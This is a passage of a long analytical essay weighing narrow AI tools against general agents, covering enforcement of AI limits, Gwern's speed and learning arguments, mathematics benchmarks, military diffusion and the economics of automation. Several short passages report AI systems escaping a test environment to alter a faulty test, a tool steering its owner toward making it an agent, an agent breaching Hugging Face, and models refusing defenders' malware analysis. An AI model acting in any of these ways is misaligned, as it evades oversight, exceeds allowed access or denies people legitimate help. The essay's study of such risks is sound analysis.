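Drexler and Aguirre both want people to combine systems. Aguirre describes composites of AI components and ordinary software that are very general and very capable under strict human control, though no single component comes close to AGI. Such a composite would have two of the three properties that define the systems he wants to ban, lacking only autonomy.

Autonomy can be easy to add. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal paper, defines it as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between a model's output and the software that carries it out. By this definition, an engineer could turn a permitted composite into a forbidden agent by deleting that step. An agent can also combine tools itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that recruit other AIs as assistants and use information tools, in effect running a team of experts. With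 access to all of Drexler's services, such an agent would have most of the abilities of a superintelligence.

Drexler replies that a group of systems does not have to behave like one agent, even if each member pursues a goal. Competing providers have no common aim. A user could ask several systems for rival plans and have others look for flaws, choosing systems with different knowledge and no memory of earlier exchanges. He thinks collusion among them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. This answers the worry that services might merge into an agent by accident, but it does not stop anyone from building an agent on purpose, which Drexler listed in 2019 among the risks of his own model. Aguirre's plan would deter that with liability and the cap on running speed, both of which need an enforcer.

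### Who would enforce the limits

An authority strong enough to stop everyone in the world from building AGI would itself be a concentration of power. Turchin's "AI police" would be an extreme case. Aguirre thinks governments would need much less power, because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips and governments could enforce limits through them. In his plan, countries would begin with their own laws and later make agreements like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

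*Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the inspections that a treaty between the United States and China might require. Auditors would check each country's data centres, and others in the chip factories would check that new chips went to approved sites. By the post's estimate, this would give the United States confidence that at least 98.5% of China's chips were in places it could audit. If China had ten million chips, up to 150,000 could still be elsewhere. That might be enough for a sizeable secret project, though one far smaller than either country could run openly.

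This is less intrusive than watching every laboratory, but all large developers would need permission from governments. Aguirre thinks the alternative is a race to AGI, which can end in four ways: an agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks every ending except the first leads to war or to AI being in charge. If he is right, inspectors in data centres are a small burden by comparison. The burden seems larger to someone who, like Horowitz, expects early leads to be hard to keep.

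Limits on computation would also miss some of the most dangerous narrow systems. AlphaFold took a tiny fraction of the computation used for GPT-4, so a program for designing pathogens could stay far below any cap meant for general models. For such tools, Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what developers may release to the public, similar to those on details of nuclear weapons and explosives. Officials would then have to oversee many more people than the owners of large data centres.

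Aguirre says political will is lacking. In Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely US voters, more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. However, the poll was published by a campaigning organisation and asked voters to choose between opposing statements, and people who favour oversight may not favour a cap that makes their own software worse. Other campaigners have settled for delay. The AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, believes people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, and in July it proposed holding it off until 2040, Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

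### Who would hold the power

Aguirre believes that companies and governments race towards AGI because they mistakenly expect it to make them powerful. He imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AGI to make faster and better decisions. The executive gets an AGI too, and its advice is so consistently good that eventually the only job left is to click "yes, go ahead". If the system then became superintelligent, the executive would be like someone running a company in which everyone else worked a hundred times faster. The AI would be making the firm's decisions, even though the firm still owned it on paper.

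A doctor, engineer or official who uses a tool still makes each decision, so power remains spread among everyone who uses such tools. But a manager with a very good tool would face the same pressure as Aguirre's executive to approve whatever the software recommends. Aguirre's argument about lost control applies mainly to systems well beyond human level, and he concedes there is a case that people could manage AGI at about the level of a human expert. A company or state that controlled such a system might, for a time, gain the power it hoped for.

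Tools can also concentrate power in their owners' hands, even if they never act on their own. A police force with its own face-recognition system and a welfare office that uses fraud scores both gain power from software that only returns an answer. Aguirre acknowledges that governments may use AI to maintain their own power, and that preventing the development of AGI would be only a first step. He doubts that making models freely available would solve the problem, because users can remove the safeguards and because Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives.

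He suggests several other remedies. Governments or non-profits could develop AI for the public. Companies could pay the people whose data they use, and a public fund could hold shares in AI firms and pay dividends to citizens. Everyone could have an AI assistant with a legal duty to put its user's interests before those of the company that made it.

Most of these remedies would spread money or give consumers more bargaining power. A dividend does not let anyone challenge a police database, and a state-owned developer is reassuring only if voters and courts can restrain the state. The assistant comes closest to addressing the problem, since it could help a claimant contest the welfare office's score if the law allows an appeal. Aguirre also sees an "acute tension" between spreading AI widely and keeping it safe, because the restrictions that keep a pathogen-design program away from terrorists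 also limit it to a few approved users.

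## The case that general agents will overtake narrow tools

Aguirre expects companies to prefer agents if nobody stops them. Gwern goes further and argues that tools will lose to agents even where the agents are worse in several respects, because agents work faster and learn better.

### Why a human step limits speed

Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a person takes up a fraction *h* of the original time and the software becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster.

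Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in tiny fractions of a second. Suppose a person who oversees the program accounts for half the delay in each decision. Making the software ten times faster would then make the whole process only 1.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast software would only double its speed. After the tenfold improvement, the person causes 91% of the remaining delay, and removing that person would make trading eleven times faster again. He thinks this is why trading firms involve so few people in these decisions, even though it makes a faulty program harder to stop. In 2012 a faulty program cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

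People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to the programs and chose between their suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and that people now contribute little beyond preparing the opening moves.

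By the same law, companies have little reason to remove the human step when the rest of the work is slow. If a drug takes six years to pass through clinical trials, a company gains almost nothing by removing a scientist who spends a day checking the software's prediction. Gwern also accepts that regulation, unusual cases and fear of rare disasters may delay agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

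### Why acting helps a system learn

Gwern gives more weight to his second argument, that agents will be more intelligent. A tool that learns from a fixed set of data is limited to what the set contains, while an agent can choose what to examine next. Suppose a system has to find the load at which a beam breaks, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.001. Choosing loads at random takes around a thousand tests, while always choosing the middle of the remaining range takes ten, because each test halves the range. Gwern cites a result of this kind for a simplified problem, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

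For some tasks, a fixed dataset would contain almost nothing useful. A robot arm that moved at random would hardly ever grip an object, so a system could not learn to grip from recordings of those movements. A system that tries a movement, sees how close it came and adjusts the next attempt can improve steadily. AlphaGo's developers first trained it to predict human players' moves, then had it play against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength. Go programs trained only on human games can also respond badly to a strategy so poor that no one in those games used it.

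Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include how a neural network divides its attention over an input, how long it computes before it answers, and which training settings an automated search picks. Developers could use all these methods and still release a product that only returns an answer, as Drexler's services would. Gwern's argument is therefore strong evidence that developers need trial and error to build good systems, but weaker evidence that the finished system has to act in the world.

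Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer, so it performs at least as well as the tool, and better where actions help. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

The proof holds for the best possible agent, but a buyer has to choose between real systems with limited training, which may not have learned when to stop using a tool. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 3 on unfinished mathematical proofs, letting it correct its own attempts, with and without a tool for searching a library of theorems. It completed 30.3% of the proofs with the search tool and 27.9% without it. Yet it failed with the tool on six proofs that it completed without it, and in one of these it kept searching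 for a theorem instead of building the proof itself. The proof about the best possible agent also leaves out safety. A company might accept slightly worse answers from a system that cannot spend the company's money or delete its files.

### How a tool might become an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines the owner of a tool that proposes plans asking it for the best way to reach some goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner has. For almost any goal, the best plan might therefore be to turn the AI into an agent that pursues that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which could involve copying the software into another product, or arranging for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

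One commenter objected that a tool told to do a task and then stop would stop. This doesn't answer Armstrong's argument, because the tool could propose a plan that makes it an agent and then stop. A better objection is that Google Maps only gives directions to the place the user asked for. It cannot consider itself as a resource, and neither can AlphaFold or a chess engine. Armstrong's argument requires a tool that can plan across many fields and has some knowledge of its own abilities. General models come much closer to this, but developers turned them into agents without any such proposal from the models.

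Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect agency to emerge from training. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the book's website, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, because hard problems have obstacles and training rewards systems that get past them. Their example is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* stresses that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve general puzzles, not to hack.

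They accept that some valuable tasks may not need such persistence. They think Alzheimer's disease might be curable with simple drug discoveries, but that curing ageing would probably require a dogged system that plans its own research. They also expect companies to want AIs that take initiative. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* reports that when some models acted a bit lazy, the companies retrained them to push harder.

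*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares's concern has force, but argues that nobody needs to build AIs with long-term goals and that the danger is smaller at intermediate levels of capability. Persisting at one task is also different from having a lasting aim. Yudkowsky and Soares are most convincing about systems that work for hours on an open-ended problem, whereas training made AlphaFold extremely effective without making it any more of an agent.

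### The tool inside the agent

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that people will build agents, and he does not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. But he thinks tools and agents specialise more than they compete. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, he points out that he could lift more with a forklift than a champion strongwoman can without one, although the forklift has no aims of its own. A language model can likewise supply intelligence to a person or an agent. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text, then turn it into a chatbot or an agent with some further training or instructions.

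In 2023, Barak estimated that in a share-trading agent built on GPT-4, the predictor would account for 99.9% of the computation. He argued that most of the training has to be in prediction, because a model could not take trillions of learning steps if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. Developers have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its attempts.

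Whatever the exact percentage, Barak expects competing agents to be more likely than a single dominant one if many agents can use the same predictor. A commenter replied that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition pushes companies to do so. Both can be right, since customers may choose the agent while a predictor provides most of its ability. But the model Barak compares to a forklift is general, so his reply doesn't support narrow tools in particular.

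### Autonomy and generality

People often merge the claim that agents beat tools with the claim that general models beat specialised ones. Most of Gwern's evidence supports only the claim about agents. High-frequency trading programs and AlphaGo are narrow systems that became faster or stronger by gaining more freedom to act, without becoming more general. Gwern also cites YouTube, which replaced software that predicted the next video with software trained to consider the later effects of its recommendations. A researcher who worked on the change called it the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. If only the claim about agents is true, narrow AI would matter as much as ever, but it could take the form of thousands of narrow agents rather than the tools Karnofsky preferred.

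Gwern supports the claim about generality by quoting Bostrom, who argues that a modern economy has too many tasks for anyone to write special-purpose software for each, and that some would change before the programmers had finished. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would therefore have a great advantage. Drexler's answer is to automate the development of new services. Bostrom's argument is about covering every task, and a specialised system could still be the best at one of them. The evidence on that differs by field.

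### Mathematics

Mathematics offers the clearest comparison, because general and specialised systems have attempted the same problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems worth 42 points. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems together reached silver-medal level, one point short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof trained on 80 million problems. For hard problems, it trained further on variants of the problem. AlphaProof solved three of the six Olympiad problems, including the hardest. The 2024 system needed two to three days, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

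In 2025 OpenAI and Google each scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Until then, specialised systems had done much better than general ones, as Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* notes. Both companies used language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, contrasted OpenAI's model with systems that researchers had spent years building to master Go or poker and little else. Google's model was less purely general, because the company had given it selected mathematical solutions and hints, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Publicly available general models were still far behind, and none that researchers tested scored more than 13 points.

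By 2026 a cheap general model could reach a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, from the coding-agent company Cline, reports a test of eight models on that year's problems, with the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, scored 30 points, one more than gold required, at a cost of 12 cents.

Specialised training still helps. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe an official entry to the 2026 olympiad that also scored 30. They used Nvidia's general model Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of it that they had trained further on proofs. On a separate set of 30 problems, worth 210 points, the unchanged model scored 162, the specialised versions 165 and 180, and all three together 188. A panel of three other AI models marked the answers.

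Writing proofs in Lean used to require a specialised model, but here too general models have caught up with most specialised ones. Letson and colleagues collected 1,000 gaps that people had left in real Lean projects. With 32 tries at each gap, the specialised Goedel Prover V2 filled 11.3% and Kimina Prover 7.7%, while the best general models filled 20.5%. The comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage because they had trained on competition problems and older versions of Lean.

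General models did better still when they could run Lean and read its error messages. Claude Opus 4.5 filled 15.4% of the gaps in 32 separate tries, but 27.1% in at most 16 tries when it saw the errors after each one. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs the same model in a simple loop. The model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model notes what it has learned and tries again, up to 50 times. It can also search the web and a library of theorems. The paper compares the agent's results with published scores on undergraduate competition problems (PutnamBench), two levels of advanced algebra (FATE-H and FATE-X) and category theory (LeanCat).

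| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X | LeanCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel Prover V2 (specialised, best of many tries) | 13.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (specialised) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.0% | no score |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple loop (general) | 54.7% | 66.0% | 24.0% | 59.0% |

Seed-Prover 1.5 was still ahead wherever it had a score, but it was allowed ten days on a specialised chip for each problem. The simple loop cost an average of $12.60 per problem. Hilbert, a system that combines general reasoning with a specialised prover, scored 55.9% on PutnamBench, about the same as the loop, but processed 1,880 million tokens (small units of text) per problem, compared with the loop's 4.2 million.

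The loop also shows how much a general model can depend on a narrow tool. On LeanCat, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 8.25% of the theorems in a single try by itself and 59% inside the loop. Lean is not AI and cannot find a proof on its own, but it reliably detects invalid ones.

General models have since moved on to research. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October 2026, presents results from what the company calls an "internal frontier model", which solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result and finds that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

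### Finance, chess and proteins

In March 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model trained on a mixture of financial documents and general text. OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model released the same month, was better than BloombergGPT at answering questions about company reports, although small models trained for a single job could still match or beat GPT-4 at some kinds of labelling. General models have improved a great deal since then. But large language models are too slow for high-frequency trading, where programs have to react within millionths of a second, because they take far longer to produce a word.

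In chess, there is little reason to replace the specialist tool with a general model. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, is free, runs on a phone and plays far better than any person. A general agent that can run programs can run Stockfish and copy its moves.

Protein prediction works in much the same way. AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had measured in experiments, and ordinary text contains very little of that information. The best specialist model still beat general models in the variant-ranking benchmark that Mungall and Joachimiak cite. The coding agents that the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes run biological design tools instead of replacing them.

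### When a small specialised model wins

According to RealKM's *The benefits of narrow AI, and the challenges in its creation* (2025), most specialised language models are general models with extra training for one task, so they retain a lot of knowledge they don't need for that task. The article argues for smaller networks that keep only the useful part.

The simplest systems can have a clear cost advantage. Letson and colleagues also tried a fixed list of standard Lean commands, which involve no AI. These filled 8.4% of the gaps, more than GPT 5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 managed in one try, including some that none of the language models could fill. Specialised AI models are less certain to save money. Hilbert used hundreds of times as many tokens as the general model in its loop, and a general model reached olympiad gold for 12 cents.

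Specialised training can make a system more reliable at a particular job. Moshkov and colleagues compared three versions of a model for checking proofs, using a set of 300 proofs. The unchanged general model accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs, while one of the specialised versions accepted only 4.5%. That version also rejected 69.1% of the correct proofs, against 22.8% for the general model. The stricter checking was worthwhile because accepting a wrong proof would end the search, while a rejected correct proof stayed in the pool for another attempt.

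Specialised models can also go out of date. Lean and its main library change often, and a model trained on old versions may need retraining. Requena and colleagues' loop needed no special training for each version, but general models can also be out of date. More than half of Gemini 3 Flash's errors in the loop came from bad imports, often of parts of the library that were outdated or did not exist.

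### What separates the fields

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, so any pattern is tentative. General models seem to overtake specialised ones where the work resembles the text they learned from, as with proofs and company reports. Specialised systems remain ahead where the answer depends on a huge calculation, as in chess, on measurements that text does not contain, as in protein structure, or where a large model is too slow, as in high-frequency trading. If a specialised system is cheap and dependable, a general agent can use it.

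A biologist who once had to learn to run a design tool can now ask an agent to do it, so the tool may become more valuable as agents improve. But the agent chooses which tool to run, so its developer could direct users towards one tool over another. Narrow products that mainly read and write text are in a weaker position, because a general model may quickly replace them. In 2025, general models beat the AI record that specialised systems had held at the olympiad in 2024.

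## The case that narrow AI spreads too widely to give lasting power

The best AI system for a job gives its owner lasting power only if rivals can't soon get something as good. Horowitz thinks they often can. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he argues that narrow AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, and that its effect on each country will depend mostly on how well the country uses it.

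### An enabling technology

Horowitz treats AI as an enabling technology like electricity, which makes many other machines possible, rather than a single-purpose technology like a missile. He sees three military roles for AI: steering drones and vehicles, interpreting information, and helping commanders coordinate a battle. Civilian software often does much the same work. For example, programs that label objects in holiday photos perform the same basic task as Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing video from drones.

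Narrow AI is comparable to electricity because the method behind it is general, even though a single system such as AlphaGo can only play Go. Engineers can train a neural network to recognise tumours, tanks or faulty parts, much as they can fit an electric motor to a lift or a sewing machine. Thousands of engineers know the method, so nobody can easily monopolise it. A particular product made with it may still be hard to copy, for example if it depends on secret data.

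### What adoption demands

Horowitz's adoption capacity theory predicts how quickly major military innovations, meaning large changes in the way armed forces fight, will spread and who will gain from them. Its predictions are based on what an innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it.

The cost of copying a military technology depends largely on the hardware and on whether civilians want the technology too. Stealth aircraft are expensive and only armed forces need them, so few countries have managed to copy them. Railways also had great military value, but businesses wanted them for moving goods, so companies built dense networks in many countries. This made it hard for any one army to keep an advantage.

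An innovation is organisationally demanding when it changes what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of its senior people. Money does not remove this obstacle, and the leading power may find it hardest to overcome because it is already doing well. Horowitz thinks this is an important way the balance of power can shift.

His main example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. Britain led the world in using battleships, and at first its navy wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot targets for its battleships. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships. Their navies realised that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield whose planes attacked the enemy directly, and this transformed naval warfare.

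Carriers did not then spread to everyone. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate them in this way and failed. When Horowitz wrote in 2018, China had been working on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Crews have to launch and recover aircraft while coordinating with the rest of the fleet, which is very difficult to learn. Skill in using carriers therefore gave an advantage that lasted for generations, long after Britain had lost the one it gained by inventing them.

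AI software should be much cheaper to adopt than an aircraft carrier. Horowitz points out that a Reaper drone that flew itself would look the same as one with a remote pilot, because only the software would differ. Training that software may take a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less.

The organisational demands vary more. Project Maven was fairly easy for the US military to accept because it did not threaten any high-status job. Armed drones that replace crewed aircraft are a bigger threat to pilots. After testing the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, the US Navy chose to buy a refuelling drone for crewed jets rather than develop an armed successor.

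### Horowitz's two scenarios

In the first scenario, military AI grows out of civilian AI. Companies sell their products abroad and copy one another's successes, and many publish their software, as Google did with its TensorFlow system in 2015. Firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could lead or follow close behind. Horowitz compares this to the late 19th-century competition in steel and chemicals, which involved many countries, rather than to the space race between two governments.

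Early leads would then be short. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, could use machines to make up for having few soldiers. If the leading forces all had systems of similar quality, they might compete on numbers, perhaps with large swarms of cheap drones. They would also compete on organisation. In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Horowitz attributes Germany's victory in France to its new way of combining them.

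In the second scenario, the most important military systems have no close civilian equivalent. Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, for example, has few commercial uses. Even image recognition has to withstand hacking and deliberate deception when an army uses it. A rival would have to steal such a system or work out how to build it, and either could take years. Leads would last longer, and competition would narrow to the existing great powers, such as the United States, China and Russia. The same would happen if training took more computing power than most countries could afford. Turchin's nuclear war planner would probably fit this scenario.

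Horowitz did not predict which scenario would prevail, and parts of both have come true. Private companies have built the most capable AI, but few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Cost is less of a barrier for many narrow systems. AlphaFold, for example, needed only a small training run. A lasting lead in narrow AI is therefore more likely to come from secret data, or from the difficulty of integrating a system into an armed force, than from computing power.

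### Diffusion and national growth

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about economic power in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) recounts that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States because it dominated new industries such as consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan never did, and Ding thinks the fear came from a widely held but mistaken theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

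Ding argues that a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by leading in its production. For example, thousands of ordinary factories that used electricity well would be worth more than a lead in making electrical equipment. He bases this on the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). Wellisz reports that Ding thinks no country can monopolise AI and advises training large numbers of engineers. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding also argues that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies.

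AI could still leave countries unequal. If Ding is right, a country that is good at adopting technology could use narrow AI to gain a large advantage in wealth and power for decades without controlling the supply of AI.

The theory is less useful for judging power inside a country. If every police force adopts face recognition, the technology has spread widely, but the people under surveillance have gained no power. The theory also fits poorly with tools that have one specialised use, such as a codebreaking machine, which can change the course of a war without raising productivity.

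### Why adoption takes so long

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the comparison with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. They argue that a method can improve suddenly, but its economic effects will take decades because people and organisations have to change how they work.

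Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, gave workers more freedom, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could only find out what worked by experimenting.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence concerns narrow systems. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior in order to set insurance terms, assess criminals, or make other decisions about them. Most still used decades-old statistical methods. One reason to adopt such systems cautiously is that they can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. The health software company Epic sold a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed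 two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. The program had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that comes too late for a useful prediction.

Developers of driverless cars faced the same difficulty. AlphaZero became better than any person at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve through practice, but developing them took more than two decades because the cars could not safely make millions of mistakes on real roads.

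Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before AI agents became common, and some of their figures on general models are old. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their economic forecast had held up fairly well by May 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about the dangers of AI, accepted that month that growth and employment still looked normal.

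"AI as Normal Technology" does not cover military AI because so much about it is secret. Michael Horowitz's theory of how military innovations spread is therefore a better guide to war, where a government can order its forces to adopt a tool that a hospital would reject as unsafe.

### Why restriction might concentrate power

A government that fears a tool may try to limit it to a few trusted holders. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation. Their examples include export controls on chips, licences to build powerful models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that these measures themselves concentrate power.

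Restrictions leave fewer suppliers, so more products depend on the same few models. A flaw in one model could expose all the products that use it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many people ran the same system. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to check the most advanced models for dangers. Governments would gain a good deal of power over what companies and scientists can publish.

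Narayanan and Kapoor develop the last point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which inspectors can track. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI has no comparable bottleneck and that open models are at most months behind the best closed ones. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open models and even paid access to closed ones. It would then have to do the same for each new dangerous technology.

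They compare this to encryption, which the US government once tried to control as an arms export. It opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and later governments undid most of these controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Aguirre would dispute the claim about bottlenecks, since his plan relies on the few companies that make advanced AI chips. He is convincing about frontier models, but Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about narrow systems, many of which need far fewer chips.

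They admit that their advice against restriction could be dangerous if superintelligence is near, because making powerful models widely available might make a superintelligence harder to control. That risk is much smaller with a narrow tool, so their case is stronger for most narrow AI than for general models.

Other writers also worry about concentrated power. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls it the greatest risk from AI and wants AI capabilities to spread widely. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes an open research centre with enough computing power to compete with the leading companies.

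But open models may not be enough to spread power. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) points out that people still need data, labour and infrastructure to use them, and that the largest companies keep their distribution networks and economies of scale. Avoiding restrictions on open models would remove only one cause of concentration.

Pathogen design is also a hard case. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) opposes centralised control of AI, yet accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger a system that could help make a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs more than a design. This would also help against attackers who do not use AI, but it depends on suppliers everywhere doing the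 checks.

### Using a lead before it disappears

A temporary lead can be enough if its holder uses it to change something permanently. Two of Horowitz's own examples support this objection. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, and Prussia was the first to combine them effectively. Other armies copied Prussia, but only after it had defeated Austria and France and united Germany. In 1940 France fell in six weeks, too quickly to learn from Germany's methods.

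The machine gun also shows how much timing can matter. It helped the attacker when only one side had it, but once both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it contributed to the stalemate of the First World War.

One reply is that slow adoption also delays the leader. The Prussian and German armies prepared their new methods before they fought. A state that suddenly acquires a powerful AI system would still have to learn how to use it, as British commanders did with Ultra. If Turchin is right that a decisive advantage from narrow AI would last no more than a year, the state might spend much of that year retraining its staff. This reply is weaker where the system fits into work the state already does. An intelligence service that reads intercepted messages every day could use a better codebreaking program almost at once.

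Horowitz thought it unlikely that the first country to build AGI would get far enough ahead to lock in its lead before others caught up. But he was writing about narrow AI and did not argue the point in detail.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a hacker can use a new capability without waiting for a large organisation to change, and that restricting access may help in the short run. They want governments to use the time gained to strengthen the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids, which are often poorly defended.

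Narayanan and Kapoor also expect defenders to benefit from the same tools. For years, free programs called fuzzers have fed software unusual inputs to find flaws, on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. But in the internet's early years, attacks by 15-year-olds brought down major websites, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread of AI to be rough too.

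Restrictions on AI tools can hinder defenders. After an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff asked leading closed models for help, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The models' safety rules blocked the work because it involved analysing malicious software, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. These were all general models, but restrictions on a specialist tool could cause the same problem.

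A short lead is most worrying if the leader can use it to get further ahead. A company might secretly use its best model to build a better one, and repeat this before anyone else sees the first. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. He argues that this would help developers make their models safer, and it would give competitors time to respond.

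A lead in narrow AI will not usually grow in this way, but it can still grow through data. Better driverless cars can drive in more places, where they collect the data that developers use to improve them further. A competitor can copy the training method, but it still has to put its own cars on the road to collect data.

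## How much economic value narrow tools can create

A tool that rivals can easily copy may make a whole country richer even if it gives nobody lasting power. The gain depends largely on the work the tool does not do. A restaurant with a machine that cooks any dish in a second still needs tables and waiters, so it will not serve a thousand times as many meals. Economists call a task like waiting tables a weak link, meaning that it limits total output because other tasks cannot substitute for it.

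### The weak-link model

Two Stanford economists, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe the economy as a set of tasks that combine to produce total output, *Y*:

*Y* = (Σ αᵢ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

*Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* done, and αᵢ is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ were one or more, an unlimited supply of a single task would make output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes every task essential. Within each task, people and machines can replace each other completely, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

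The arithmetic is simplest when σ is one half. Suppose a tool makes some tasks *x* times more productive, those tasks make up a share *s* of all costs, and the labour and capital in the other tasks stay the same. Output then rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*x*). This is Amdahl's law again, which Gwern uses to show how a slow human step holds back a fast program.

If the tasks a narrow system performs make up a share *s* = 5% of all costs, a tenfold improvement in those tasks raises output by 4.7%. An infinite improvement, which makes the tasks free, multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*), a gain of 5.3%. So a system that already does these tasks ten times better than people did would add little by improving further. If the free tasks made up half of all costs, output would double.

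These figures are for the case where the freed workers and machines stay idle. If all of them could move to the remaining tasks and work equally well there, each remaining task would get 1/(1 − *s*) times as much input, and output would rise by that factor on top of the gain already counted. With σ at one half, making the tasks behind half of all costs free would then quadruple output. For other values of σ, the gain is 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) if the freed inputs stay idle, and to the power 1/(1 − σ) if they move.

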